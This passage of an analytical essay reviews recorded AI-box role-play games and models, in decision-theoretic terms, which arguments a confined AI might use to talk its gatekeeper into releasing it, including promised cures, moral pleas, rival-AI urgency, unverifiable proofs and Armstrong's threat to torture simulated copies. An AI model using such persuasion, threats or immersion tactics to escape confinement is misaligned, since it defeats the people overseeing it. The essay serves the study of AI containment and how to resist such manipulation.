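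Tuxedage asked the players for probability estimates before and after each of these three games. The gatekeepers' figures for an oracle are their estimates of the chance that a real artificial general intelligence would beat them in a similar game.

| Gatekeeper | Gatekeeper's estimate that Tuxedage would win | Tuxedage's own estimate | Chance that a real oracle would beat this gatekeeper, before and after | Released Tuxedage? |
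|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoundLogic | 1%, raised to 10% after hearing about his earlier games | 95% | 30%, then 99–100% | Yes |
| Alexei | 2% | 90% | 99%, then over 99.9% | No |
| Anonymous | Under 1% | 85% | 50%, then over 80% | No |

Tuxedage and the gatekeepers both expected to win all three games. Tuxedage won one and the gatekeepers won two, so the gatekeepers' forecasts were somewhat better, though still too confident. Tuxedage conceded that even his 95% forecast for the game he won had been too high.

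After playing, all three gatekeepers, including the two who had won, thought a real AI was more likely to beat them than they had before. They had faced tactics they hadn't foreseen. Alexei concluded that failing to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate whether one exists. The anonymous gatekeeper said he had played to prove that winning would be trivial, but that winning had shown him it wasn't.

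But these are the impressions of people who had each paid at least $20, and in two cases $300, to play. Tuxedage wondered whether he had won by luck and impressed his gatekeepers through "post-purchase rationalization", meaning that people who have paid for something like to think it was worth the price. He left the question to his readers. The gatekeepers' reports of the conversation, such as nearly giving in, seem more useful than their new percentages for a real AI, since none of them had dealt with one.

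Tuxedage later announced the second of his two wins as the AI player, again against someone who wished to remain anonymous. This win is much harder to assess than the first because it came with no testimony from the gatekeeper.

MixedNuts read the log of the game against SoundLogic and confirmed the result, and Alexei did the same for the first anonymous game. Tuxedage called his checker only "sorta independent", which is about right, since both men had played against him and been impressed. But neither had an obvious reason to lie, and both knew the game well enough to notice if a player had broken the rules.

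### Published logs

Some players have published full transcripts of their games. On 27 January 2012 the LessWrong member Dorikka posted one under the title "AI Box Log". When readers later discussed another transcript, one said that several had appeared, that most were pretty boring, and that he couldn't recall any in which the gatekeeper lost. Another reader suggested that winning gatekeepers are happy to publish because they just refuse, which is no secret. A winning AI player who publishes loses surprise in the next game.

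The exception, dated 12 September 2015, is *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015), which describes an escape and includes parts of the log. pinkgothic wrote the post for Google+, where the audience differed from LessWrong's, and for transparency changed only the formatting and added a preamble. One of the players admits in the log to feeling "kind of bad about it", and a reader wondered whether that was an understatement.

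Readers can see some of what the AI player wrote in pinkgothic's game and judge whether it would have worked on them, which Yudkowsky's secrecy rule prevents. This makes the game more valuable than a secret win of the same kind.

### The games since 2022

On 31 August 2022 a LessWrong member called Double asked whether people were still interested in the experiment. Double soon played a game as the AI, and the gatekeeper won. An account of the game, "Gatekeeper Victory: AI Box Reflection", appeared on 9 September.

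*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a 2024 game that its author, datawitch, lost to Ra. Datawitch at first brushed off Ra's challenge, believing that losing was impossible and that the game would waste two hours. They lived together and played from separate rooms. They bet no money, since $20 meant nothing to datawitch and a sum large enough to matter would have been too much for Ra. They didn't announce the game publicly beforehand, but datawitch told a few friends and agreed to post about the result.

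After about four hours datawitch let Ra out and lay face down on the desk until Ra knocked on the door. "Part of me couldn't believe I had actually given in", datawitch wrote, and part still couldn't at the time of writing. datawitch drew lessons mostly about people, concluding that human persuasion is more powerful than expected and that a mind Ra could get into might be open to others as well. The game changed datawitch's views on AI less, because datawitch had already believed that a superintelligence could get out and said that winning wouldn't have changed this.

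Ra is an unusual stand-in for a boxed AI because it had lived with the gatekeeper, datawitch, and knew datawitch well. Datawitch anticipated this objection, arguing that an AI could learn as much from chat logs in which someone had confided in a friend. That is true if the AI has such logs, but its developers can choose to withhold them.

Datawitch kept the log secret and said the conversation would have gone differently without an expectation of privacy, because it contained many things datawitch wouldn't want on a public forum. The result therefore came from a private game between people who trusted each other. A gatekeeper who expected colleagues to read every message might have said less and given Ra less to use.

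Several readers were still certain they could hold out. One offered ten-to-one odds, putting up at least $10,000 of his own money against $1,000, and proposed a referee acceptable to both sides, but predicted that nobody would take the bet. Other readers mentioned games they had won as gatekeeper but never written up, including one from about 2015 won "with ease". SoundLogic's earlier wins aren't recorded as separate games either. In 2013, Tuxedage thought that people had played a great many games and that an escape was definitely the exception.

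Language models have also been tried in the game, but without a clear result so far. On 20 October 2025 someone tried the set-up with Claude, Anthropic's language model. In one version Claude was assigned the role of an investigator talking to a confined superintelligence, and in another the role of the confined AI. Both times it began by examining its instructions and suspecting that they were meant to manipulate it. Yudkowsky's rules would allow a gatekeeper to do this, but an AI player that questions the premise has hardly begun trying to persuade the gatekeeper.

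### The results together

The table lists the games with a known result, with Corwin's 26 games grouped as one entry. The last column shows whether anyone outside the game has seen its log. A public statement by the two players doesn't count as a check.

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Stakes and length | AI released? | Log seen by an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 to the gatekeeper for holding out; at least 2 hours | Yes | None known |
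| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 on the same terms; at least 2 hours | Yes | None known |
| By July 2002 | Justin Corwin | 26 people he approached | No time limit | Often, but the count is second-hand | None known |
| By October 2008 | Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars offered for an escape; at least 2 hours | Yes | None known |
| By October 2008 | Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | As above | No | None known |
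| By October 2008 | Yudkowsky | D. Alex | As above | No | None known |
| October 2008 | Ron Garret | Unnamed | 2 hours | No | None known |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | MixedNuts (Leotal) | About 6 hours | No | None known |
| By September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | No money; 1 hour 20 minutes | No, the AI player conceded | None known |
| By September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play and $40 for an escape; about 2 hours | Yes | Yes, by MixedNuts |
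| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play and $750 for an escape; 2.5 hours | No | None known |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | As above; 5 hours | No | Yes, by Alexei |
| By December 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | — | Yes | None known |
| September 2015 | pinkgothic | Unnamed | — | Yes | Yes, parts are public |
| September 2022 | Double | Unnamed | — | No | None known |
| 2024 | Ra | datawitch | No money; about 4 hours | Yes | None known |

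## Which arguments give a gatekeeper reason to open the box

A gatekeeper can make a mistake by releasing a dangerous AI or by keeping a safe one locked up and losing the good it could have done. The worse the first mistake is compared with the second, the stronger an argument for release needs to be.

### The release threshold

Let p be the probability that the AI is safe, B the gain from releasing a safe AI, and L the loss from releasing a dangerous one. Count leaving the AI in the box as zero. Release then has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if

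p > L / (B + L).

If the catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as the benefits would be good (B = 1 and L = 99), the gatekeeper should open the box only if p, the probability that the AI is safe, exceeds 0.99. A gatekeeper who is 98% sure that the AI is safe should still refuse, because the expected loss from release (0.02 × 99 = 1.98) is greater than the expected gain (0.98 × 1 = 0.98).

These numbers are only an illustration, and anyone who expects a dangerous AI to kill everybody will want a much larger L. B should count only the good a safe AI could do outside the box but not inside it, since a boxed AI can already answer questions. The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, which may give a gatekeeper reason to keep the box closed even when p is slightly above the threshold.

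The likelihood ratio of a message is how many times more likely a safe AI is to send it than a dangerous one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the AI is safe after the message are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The threshold of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1, so a gatekeeper who starts from even odds needs a ratio above 99. One who starts out 90% confident that the AI is safe needs a ratio above 11, and one who starts out 10% confident needs a ratio above 891.

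### Why pleas carry so little information

If a safe AI and a dangerous AI are equally likely to write "I only want to help", the likelihood ratio is 1, and the message should not change the gatekeeper's confidence that the AI is safe. This is true however moving or well written the plea is, because a dangerous AI that writes well can move people too.

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for this sort of message, which the sender gives up nothing to send and the receiver can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who writes to a receiver, whose action then determines both their payoffs. When the two want somewhat different things, the sender can credibly reveal only a range in which the truth lies. For example, an adviser who always wants a client to spend a little too much can't credibly name the exact sum the client should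 spend, but may be able to say credibly whether it is high or low. Messages carry more information when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

Talk can be informative, and *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) criticised economists for sometimes assuming that it is never credible. But talk is especially weak evidence when an AI is asking to be released. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT notes, gives the example of a sender who always wants the receiver to take the same one of two actions, and no message from that sender is informative in equilibrium. If one message made release more likely than another, both kinds of AI would send it, so the gatekeeper would learn nothing from it.

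An AI's modesty doesn't prove that it is safe. A safe AI might say that it isn't sure of its own values and would rather stay in the box for now. If saying so made gatekeepers more likely to release it later, a patient dangerous AI would say it too.

Wolitzky's notes give one exception, in which a seller has two goods, knows what each is worth to the buyer, and cares only about making a sale. She gains nothing by lying about which good is better, so the buyer can believe her about that, and in the worked example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The buyer has no such reason to believe her if she says both are excellent. An AI's claim to be safe is like the claim that both goods are excellent, although its advice on which of two research problems to try first might be like the claim about which good is better.

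The equilibrium argument depends on a dangerous AI knowing what a safe one would say and being able to imitate it. A clumsy dangerous AI might give itself away. Suppose that a dangerous AI makes a revealing slip in one conversation out of five and a safe AI never does. A conversation without a slip then has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, which raises the gatekeeper's confidence that the AI is safe from 50% to about 56%. Twenty-one such conversations would bring the combined ratio above 99 if each were an independent test, but an AI that can hide its aims in one conversation can probably hide them in the next.

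*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and verifiable information, which people can withhold but can't lie about, at the other. A gatekeeper would much rather have verifiable information. If developers can inspect an AI's records themselves, the gatekeeper learns something when the AI hides some of them.

Independent tests can therefore provide evidence of safety that a plea can't, provided that dangerous AIs usually fail them. If every safe AI passes a test and one dangerous AI in ten also passes, the ratio is 10, and a gatekeeper who began at even odds becomes about 91% confident that the AI is safe. Reaching the threshold takes a test that fewer than one dangerous AI in 99 can pass. The gatekeeper also has to know how often dangerous AIs pass, which is hard to measure without many of them to test.

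### Promised benefits

*AI-Box Experiment*, an unsigned web page listing tactics for AI players, suggests arguing that a boxed AI can help fewer people and that releasing it would save lives. This argument could lower the threshold for release by raising the gatekeeper's estimate of B, though it doesn't make the AI any more likely to be safe. If the gatekeeper decides that B is 10 and not 1, p needs to exceed only about 0.91. If the AI had even odds of being safe, the benefits would have to be larger than the harm from a catastrophe to justify release.

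The gatekeeper can check some of the AI's claims without trusting it, since public records show how many people die of a disease each year. The gatekeeper can't so easily check whether the AI needs to be free to help them. If it has found a cure, it can type out the recipe. The recipe could be a trick, but the gatekeeper can have other people study it before anyone uses it, which isn't possible with a release.

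A reader of Tuxedage's account of his 2013 wins described how this argument can mislead people who like to calculate. A full calculation would add up endless possible consequences of releasing the AI and of keeping it in. The AI picks out bad consequences of staying in and good consequences of getting out. A listener who multiplies each of these by a plausible probability and adds them up will mistake the total for an expected value, though it covers only the consequences the AI chose to mention.

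The AI could also offer a trade in which it provides the cure first and is released afterwards. Another reader of the same account thought this should end in "one big impasse", because neither side has any reason to keep the bargain. The gatekeeper can take the cure and then refuse to release the AI, and nobody can hold the AI to a promise of good behaviour once it is out.

A gatekeeper can infer little about safety even from a cure that works, because a dangerous AI that wanted to be trusted would supply a real one. A working cure is good evidence that the AI is very capable, which raises both B and L.

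### The wrong of imprisoning a mind

The AI may argue that it is conscious and has done nothing wrong, so locking it up is unjust. One of Tuxedage's readers suggested that reasonable people would ignore an AI's calculations. Another replied that such people would respond instead to the argument that imprisoning the innocent is unchristian or illiberal. A third agreed that it would be immoral to lock up an uploaded human mind or anything reasonably equivalent.

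Unlike the promise of benefits, this plea doesn't depend on what the AI will do after its release. It gives the gatekeeper a reason to think that confinement is itself a harm. Call that harm C. Since a dangerous AI that has not yet hurt anyone is also innocent, C applies to both kinds, and release is better than confinement if

p > (L − C) / (B + L).

With B = 1 and L = 99, a moral harm of 9 lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90, and a harm of 49 lowers it to 0.50. Someone who thinks the AI may be suffering terribly, or that very many AIs are boxed, could reach figures like these without making a mistake in reasoning.

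But a mind can be both conscious and dangerous, so establishing that the AI is conscious doesn't raise p. The AI could also say it suffers whether or not it does, so its report is weak evidence unless the developers can check it independently. If they do accept that it suffers, they could give it better conditions or more company without letting it out, or pause it and keep the saved copy until they know more. Societies quarantine innocent people who carry a dangerous infection, and most people accept this if the quarantine is humane and no longer than necessary. The moral plea is a good reason to treat a boxed AI decently and finish the safety tests quickly, but it is a reason for release only if every other remedy fails and C is enormous.

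### A worse AI is coming elsewhere

*AI-Box Experiment* also suggests telling the gatekeeper that somebody, perhaps a foreign country, will inevitably build and release another AI, so it would be better to release this one first because the gatekeeper at least knows it. This changes the value of doing nothing, which was zero in the earlier arguments.

Let r be the probability that another AI causes the same catastrophe if this one stays in the box, and suppose that a safe AI, once released, would prevent it. Leaving the box shut now has an expected value of −rL, so release is better if

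p > (1 − r)L / (B + L).

A gatekeeper who expects the world to be lost anyway has less to protect by keeping the box closed. If the chance of that loss, r, is 0.1, the probability of being safe that the AI needs falls from 0.99 to about 0.89. If r is 0.5, it falls to 0.495, so an AI with an even chance of being safe would qualify. In theory, this is by far the strongest argument that doesn't involve a threat.

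The argument for releasing the AI to stop a rival depends on two claims that the AI has reason to exaggerate. The first is that the rival is close and dangerous. A gatekeeper can investigate this through other people and shouldn't take the AI's word for it, especially if the AI says there is no time to check. The second is that the AI could stop the rival once released, which nobody outside the box can easily confirm. If it couldn't, releasing it would add a second danger without removing the first.

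The argument also leaves out other ways to respond to a rival. People could warn its developers or their own government, and ask the boxed AI for defensive measures that human experts can examine. The page's idea that the gatekeeper should act while still in control is also odd, because the gatekeeper would lose control by releasing the AI.

### Proof of good intentions

The AI could offer to prove that it is safe, perhaps by showing its source code or a formal argument that its goals are harmless. This is the only one of the five arguments that could raise p, the probability that the AI is safe, enough to justify opening the box, because a dangerous AI shouldn't be able to produce a valid proof of its safety.

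A proof that the gatekeeper can't follow is still no better evidence than an unsupported claim. A capable AI could put a deliberate flaw in a long argument, and a person might read it ten times without finding the flaw. A simple program that checks each step would help, if people wrote it and the AI had no access to it. The likelihood ratio would then depend on how often safe and dangerous AIs get a proof accepted. If half of the safe AIs and one in 20 of the dangerous ones succeed, the ratio is 10. Starting from even odds, the ratio clears the threshold only if fewer than one dangerous AI in 198 succeeds.

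Making sure a proof is about the right thing is harder than checking its logic. A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the code in the proof is the code on the machine, or that the mathematical definition of "never harms a human" matches what people mean by those words. A dangerous AI could therefore offer a valid proof of the wrong thing, so the people outside would have to choose the definition and inspect the machine themselves. They couldn't do this in the role-play games, because the rules let the AI player dictate the results.

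### The threat to copy the gatekeeper

The best-known argument of this kind is a threat. Armstrong published it in the post *The AI in a box boxes you*, dated 2 February 2010 on LessWrong. The AI tells its gatekeeper, Dave, that unless he releases it, it will make several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. This may not move Dave if he cares little about copies, but the AI adds that each copy will start in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and that it will torture only those who refuse to let it out. It then asks how sure he is that he is outside the box, since he could be one of the copies.

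If there are N copies and one original, then N + 1 people have just read the same message and can't tell from their experience which of them they are. If Dave considers himself equally likely to be any of them, the probability that he is a copy is

N / (N + 1).

With one copy, the probability that Dave is a copy is 1/2. With 99 copies it is 0.99, and with a million it is 0.999999. If he is a copy, refusing means torture, and agreeing does no damage because a copy has no real box to open. A selfish Dave therefore seems to have an excellent reason to say yes. The original Dave reasons the same way, so he lets the AI out.

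The equal division of probability comes from an older puzzle. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2004) imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force tells him that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga argues that when people in the same possible world have indistinguishable experiences, each should consider himself equally likely to be any of them. Dr. Evil should therefore think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should surrender.

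To defend the principle, Elga describes a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. They let only Al wake up if it lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga holds that whoever wakes up should still give heads a 10% chance, because he has learned nothing about the coin. Together with two less controversial premises, this implies that Al and the duplicate should each think he is equally likely to be either man.

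Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that Elga's argument is circular. Waking up gives the man evidence about the coin if he already has an opinion about who he is. By their formula, a man who is 90% confident of being Al should raise his credence in heads from 10% to 50%. His credence in heads stays at 10% only if he started with equal credences about who he is, which is what Elga was trying to prove. They still consider equal credence a reasonable default, and agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

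Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, rejects the indifference principle itself. He thinks it treats uncertainty, where there may be no good reason to assign a particular probability, as if it were risk, where there is such a reason. He also shows that it conflicts with a standard rule of probability when there are infinitely many duplicates. He notes that on some theories of knowledge the original and the copy don't have the same evidence. For example, if part of a person's evidence is that he has hands, he can rule out being a brain in a vat.

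So the gatekeeper doesn't have to accept N/(N + 1) as the probability that he is a copy. But rejecting that figure is a rather weak defense. If Dave really believed that a million copies of him were reading the same words, it would be strange for him to be sure he was the original. He would do better to question whether the copies exist.

Dr. Evil knows that the Philosophy Defense Force never sends false or misleading messages, but Dave has no such assurance about the AI. If the AI claims to have made N copies of Dave, and he gives that claim probability q after thinking it over, his probability of being a copy is q × N/(N + 1), which is never greater than q. When q is 1%, it makes almost no difference whether the AI claims a thousand copies or a trillion. Elga's principle applies only within a single possible world, so it doesn't require Dave to believe a world is real merely because it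 would contain more people like him. Elga calls the stronger version, which would require this, absurd.

There are good reasons for a low q. To copy Dave, the AI would need detailed information about his brain, but it has only what he types. It would also need enough computing power to run the copies. Dave's colleagues know what hardware is in the box, and if it couldn't run even one human mind, the threat is a bluff. They have to rule out even one copy, because one is enough for odds of 1/2.

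Elga's treatment of memory suggests that Dave can rely on his memories of the hardware, even though the AI could have invented them if he is a copy. A faithful copy's memories are accurate about what happened to the original, and wrong only about which of the two he is. So if Dave is a faithful copy, the box is as small as he remembers, and couldn't have made him. The remaining possibility is that the AI invented his whole past. This is an ordinary sceptical hypothesis, like the idea that nothing exists but one deluded brain, and Elga thinks it reasonable to give such hypotheses very little credence.

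The threat is harder to dismiss for a gatekeeper who cares about the copies for their own sake, because the expected suffering grows with N. With millions of victims, it could be large even if q is small. But an AI that might harm minds in a small box could harm far more of them with all the computers in the world, so letting it out to protect the copies would put more minds at risk.

The threat also gives Dave evidence about whether the AI is safe. Suppose one in a thousand safe AIs would ever threaten mass torture, and one in ten dangerous AIs would. The likelihood ratio is then 0.01, so a gatekeeper who started at even odds should now think the AI has about a 1% chance of being safe. This argument lowers p, while the other four leave it unchanged or might raise it.

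A gatekeeper can also adopt a policy of never rewarding threats. If Dave is known to switch off any AI that threatens him, an AI that can predict him well gains nothing by threatening him. An AI that does so anyway either can't predict him well, which makes it rather unlikely that it can create perfect copies of him, or has decided to threaten people whatever they do. The second possibility is a weakness in the policy. Dave and the AI can each commit to holding firm whatever the other does, in which case the AI carries out its threat and both are worse off. But if gatekeepers give in, later AIs will learn that threats work.

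Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with his conclusion, because Dr. Evil could protect himself by installing hundreds of brains in vats on his base, each in the same state of mind as him and set to be tortured if it ever surrendered. The Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. A gatekeeper could in principle do the same by arranging for someone to create copies of the gatekeeper and reward those who refuse to open the box, but giving the AI less hardware would be far simpler. A blog post, *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), compares Elga's case to a similar scheme for deterring AIs. The blogger guesses that Elga would not surrender if someone really put him in Dr. Evil's position, but admits that nobody can test this.

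### Why people may yield to a bad argument

Gatekeepers can still release an AI without a good reason, and an argument only has to persuade them for long enough to open the box. SoundLogic wasn't sure at first about his decision to release Tuxedage, but after a fair bit of thought he said he didn't endorse it. He wouldn't call it a spur-of-the-moment lapse, because it had lasted quite a while, and he suggested that Tuxedage had put him into a "let the AI out of the box phase".

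Sympathy is probably the simplest reason a gatekeeper would open the box. Tuxedage tells gatekeepers to do everything they can to resist empathizing with the AI or the person playing it, and advises against playing with friends. He suspects that good novelists would play the AI better than he did, since they know how to make readers care about a character. A moral plea may succeed through sympathy even with a gatekeeper who knows every objection to it.

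Curiosity leads some people to listen who might otherwise never have done so. SoundLogic, for example, wanted to find out how he would respond. One of Tuxedage's readers thought that not understanding how gatekeepers lose might be a very good predictor of losing. Curiosity is also a problem in a real laboratory, because people build an AI like this to hear what it has to say.

Immersion matters too. The method Tuxedage was saving for last relied on making the gatekeeper lose their sense of reality, which took time. SoundLogic said afterwards that it would have worked on him if done right. Tuxedage also hints that an AI player can confuse the gatekeeper with several layers of reality inside the story. Armstrong's AI does something similar to Dave. A threat that sounds silly at first might no longer seem so after three hours in the story. Other readers remained baffled that words in a chat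 window could affect anyone so strongly, which is understandable, since most of them had never played.

One unusual weakness in a gatekeeper is the habit of acting on any argument they can't refute. Most people, if a stranger proved to them that they should hand over their savings, would assume the proof contained a mistake and keep the money. One of Tuxedage's readers wondered whether people on LessWrong let the AI out because they were too good at taking arguments seriously. Another compared the game to persuading a two-year-old who hates you to eat vegetables. The child is far less intelligent than the adult but can still win by being stubborn.

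This kind of stubbornness is more rational than it looks. When a much cleverer and possibly hostile speaker presents an argument, the listener's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that the argument is sound. If the gatekeeper would miss the flaw in a bad argument nine times out of ten, failing to find one favors the argument being sound by a likelihood ratio of at most 10/9. One reader who was confident of resisting said that people make the mistake of updating far too much on the points the AI raises, by as much as the AI tells them to, while leaving their other beliefs unchanged.

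### Committing in advance

Tuxedage's first piece of advice to gatekeepers is to commit beforehand to keeping the AI in, whatever happens during the game. He also tells them to give half-hearted replies to hard questions and to remember that "illogic is on your side". This is good advice in a game, because there is no real AI and the gatekeeper loses nothing by refusing to release a safe one.

A real gatekeeper who always refused would also keep every safe AI in the box. At even odds and B = 1, this gives up an expected gain of 0.5 compared with a perfect judge, but no one judges perfectly. A gatekeeper who listens carefully might release 90% of safe AIs and be fooled by only 1% of dangerous ones. This gatekeeper would gain an average of 0.45 from the safe AIs and lose 0.495 to the dangerous ones, which is slightly worse than never listening. If only 0.5% of dangerous AIs fooled the gatekeeper,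 the loss would fall to about 0.25, and using judgement would be better than always refusing. With these stakes, gatekeepers should use their own judgement only if they would release fewer than one in 110 dangerous AIs.

If L were only 9 times B, the same careful gatekeeper would do much better than the stubborn one, losing 0.045 to the dangerous AIs while still gaining 0.45 from the safe ones. Permanent refusal therefore makes sense only for people who think the catastrophe would be far worse than the benefits would be good, or who doubt their ability to tell safe AIs from dangerous ones. Most advocates of boxing hold at least one of these views.

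A laboratory may not be able to keep refusing forever anyway. *How do we align an AGI without getting socially engineered* argues that a boxed AI will almost certainly be deleted, escape or be deployed eventually, and that overconfident managers will probably force the researchers to deploy it. A gatekeeper's private vow doesn't bind those managers, so if they lose patience and overrule the gatekeeper, the vow will have delayed the decision without improving it.

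Developers would do better to commit to a procedure than to a flat refusal. Before the first conversation, they could write down which tests the AI must pass and who will run them, and agree that nothing the AI says to the gatekeeper will count in favour of release. The gatekeeper can then admit that an argument seems unanswerable and still refuse, because release depends only on the tests. A safe AI could get out by passing them, but it may have to wait a long time for tests that can distinguish it from a dangerous one. Until then, it would stay confined just as it would under a flat refusal.

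## What the games can and cannot prove

Yudkowsky sometimes calls the game an experiment or a simulation, but he describes the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence" and leaves readers to decide whether that is better than nothing. If the question is only whether such a release is possible, the evidence is much better than nothing, because one genuine case would settle it.

A single genuine release, in which the players told the truth and the gatekeeper was really resolved, would show that a resolved gatekeeper can be talked into releasing an AI. If each of the seven individual releases on record had only an even chance of being genuine, and those chances were independent, the probability that none was genuine would be 1 in 128. They aren't fully independent, because most of the players belonged to one small community and could have shared a motive for exaggerating. Still, SoundLogic had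 won all his earlier games as gatekeeper, and an outsider read the log of his defeat, so rejecting all seven would take considerable scepticism.

One reader of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* thought the point still mattered in practice. AI companies screen a model before giving it contact with the outside world, partly by having people read and approve what it writes. The reader suspected that many of those people consider themselves immune to persuasion. One genuine win for the AI is enough to make that an unsafe assumption for a screening procedure, but it doesn't show how often the procedure would fail.

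### Five games and a very wide interval

Yudkowsky won three of his five games, or 60%. An exact 95% confidence interval for his success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. If his true rate were at the lower end, he would win three or more of five games only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, he would win three or fewer equally rarely. His record is therefore consistent with either usually failing or almost always succeeding.

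Even this interval is too generous, because it assumes that the chance of winning was the same in every game and that Yudkowsky had fixed the number of games in advance. He stopped because he was losing, and a player who quits after a defeat tends to leave a record that looks worse than his ability. Nobody knows whether he had a rule for stopping, but if it was to stop at the second loss, the last game was bound to be a loss. The standard correction leaves that game out, which gives three wins in four, or 75%.

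### Who played, and which games people heard about

The gatekeepers were not a random sample. Yudkowsky found his first two on mailing lists whose members already took superhuman AI seriously, and the AI player has more ways to persuade someone who thinks AI might save or destroy the world than someone who finds the subject silly. Later gatekeepers often paid to play because they were curious about how they would lose.

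These people suited Yudkowsky's original purpose, which was to test confident advocates of boxing. But a laboratory can learn very little from them about how its own staff would do. Nobody has run a series of games with trained security staff, or with people whose job is to oversee an AI.

Unreported games distort the record further. In the thread under datawitch's account, a reader who had once won as gatekeeper wondered whether other winning gatekeepers also kept quiet because the result seemed predictable. Suppose that AI players win 2 of 40 games, a success rate of 5%. If people write up both wins but only a quarter of the losses, the public record contains 2 wins and 9 or 10 losses, an apparent success rate of about 17%.

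Leaving out Justin Corwin's series, whose count is second-hand, 7 of the 15 games with a known result (47%) ended in the AI's release. Nobody knows what fraction of the AI's losses were recorded. If the record includes every win but only one loss in four, the true rate would be about 18%. If it includes only one loss in ten, the rate would be 8%.

There is also some bias in the other direction, because a gatekeeper who gave in may be too embarrassed to say so. Announcing every game beforehand, as Yudkowsky recommended, would address both problems, but players haven't done it consistently. Unreported losses can inflate the success rate, so reporting bias makes any estimate of how likely release is much less reliable. It doesn't weaken the claim that release is possible, because leaving out losses can't create a win that never took place.

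### Secrecy and the publicity theory

The secrecy rule weakens a gatekeeper's statement "I let the AI out" as evidence. A critic in the same thread pointed out that the AI player might have bribed the gatekeeper to say it, or that the gatekeeper might have been persuaded by something that no real laboratory would have. Readers could check a log for signs of either.

The critic suggested a compromise. With both players' permission, a trusted third party would read the log and publish only the answers to a few questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a real bribe and whether the gatekeeper had given in because they wanted to publicize AI safety. This would be a clear improvement and take almost no effort. But it would miss any flaw that nobody had thought to ask about, and people can disagree about what counts as a flaw.

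Full secrecy also removes the gatekeeper's fear of looking foolish, which staff at a real laboratory would still have. Without that fear, the players may learn more about how a private conversation can affect someone and less about what would happen at work.

The most common suspicion is that gatekeepers gave in to publicise the danger of AI. A reader of *Shut up and do the impossible!* suggested how the conversation might go. The AI player first convinces the gatekeeper that someone will eventually build a self-improving AI, that it will be extremely dangerous, and that it will always be able to talk its way out by means no human player has. The player then argues that if the gatekeeper publicly reported that the box had held, people would be encouraged to rely on boxes, which could contribute to the destruction of humanity. The $10 at stake is trivial by comparison, the player concludes,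 so the ethical choice is to announce a release and never explain it.

The reader who constructed this argument thought it would have worked on him, but he didn't think Yudkowsky had used it, because it would bend a rule Yudkowsky had set himself. Yudkowsky denies breaking the spirit of the game, but he would presumably deny it either way, so his behaviour is better evidence than his word. Carl Shulman, his third gatekeeper, has argued that someone who had won by collusion would be unlikely to have gone on to play two more games for large sums and lose them. Yudkowsky evidently thought he could win those games.

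This is a good argument that Yudkowsky was sincere. It is a weaker defence of the gatekeepers, since one of them could have decided to help the cause without being asked. But that theory fits Shulman badly, because he still recommended boxes after his game. It also requires the AI player to change the mind of someone chosen as an advocate of boxing, which would itself take a fair amount of persuasion.

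Two readers disagreed about whether a release should count if the gatekeeper gives in for the sake of publicity. One thought it should, since the AI player would have convinced the gatekeeper that gatekeepers are fallible, which was the point of the exercise. The other compared it to faking the cloning of Sasquatch out of a sincere belief that Sasquatch could be cloned. The second reader is right, because such a release shows what the gatekeeper believes about boxes without testing that belief, as the game was supposed to do.

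### Ten dollars and an imaginary AI

Yudkowsky's only two losses came in the three games played for large sums. Some readers concluded, much as Shulman did, that people with something real to lose are almost immune to his persuasion.

Five games are weak evidence that the stakes affected the results. If the stakes made no difference and Yudkowsky's two losses fell at random, both would be among the three high-stakes games 30% of the time. Shulman says he meant to be indifferent to the money, and counting his game as low-stakes lowers the figure to 10%. That is more suggestive, but readers spotted the pattern only after seeing the results, and reclassifying Shulman's game is the sort of adjustment that makes a pattern look neater. The large bets may also have affected Yudkowsky, who had a good deal to win. One of his readers quoted Benjamin Franklin's warning that when two equally good players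 play for a considerable sum, the one who loves money most will lose.

A bigger bet may not make the game more realistic. A gatekeeper who will lose $5,000 by opening the box has a reason to refuse even when convinced that, within the story, release would be best for everyone. Some readers therefore prefer a game without money, provided the gatekeeper takes the role seriously, which is hard for someone who knows the decision has no real consequences.

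A more basic objection is that there was no AI to be afraid of. One of datawitch's readers pointed out that datawitch knew letting Ra out would not unleash a malign superintelligence, and asked how the game could predict what datawitch would do with a real one. Datawitch replied that the stakes were lower but the guard's task was also much easier. A game lasts a few hours, whereas guarding a real AI would be a full-time job, and the person playing the AI isn't superintelligent. Datawitch didn't claim that these differences cancel out, and called the result "at least weak evidence".

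The games seem to be weak evidence. Without a real AI, the gatekeeper risks nothing by indulging their curiosity but also has no real benefits to hope for, so the games could make the danger look either larger or smaller than it is. To find out which, researchers would have to vary what the gatekeeper stands to gain and lose.

### From a human persuader to a superhuman one

Many people also conclude from the games that if a human can talk someone into giving wider access, a superintelligence certainly could. That conclusion depends on four premises.

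- The AI player won by persuasion, without bribery or collusion.
- Whatever persuaded the gatekeeper would still work if it came from a real machine in a real laboratory.
- The AI is at least as good at this as the human player, and knows at least as much about the gatekeeper.
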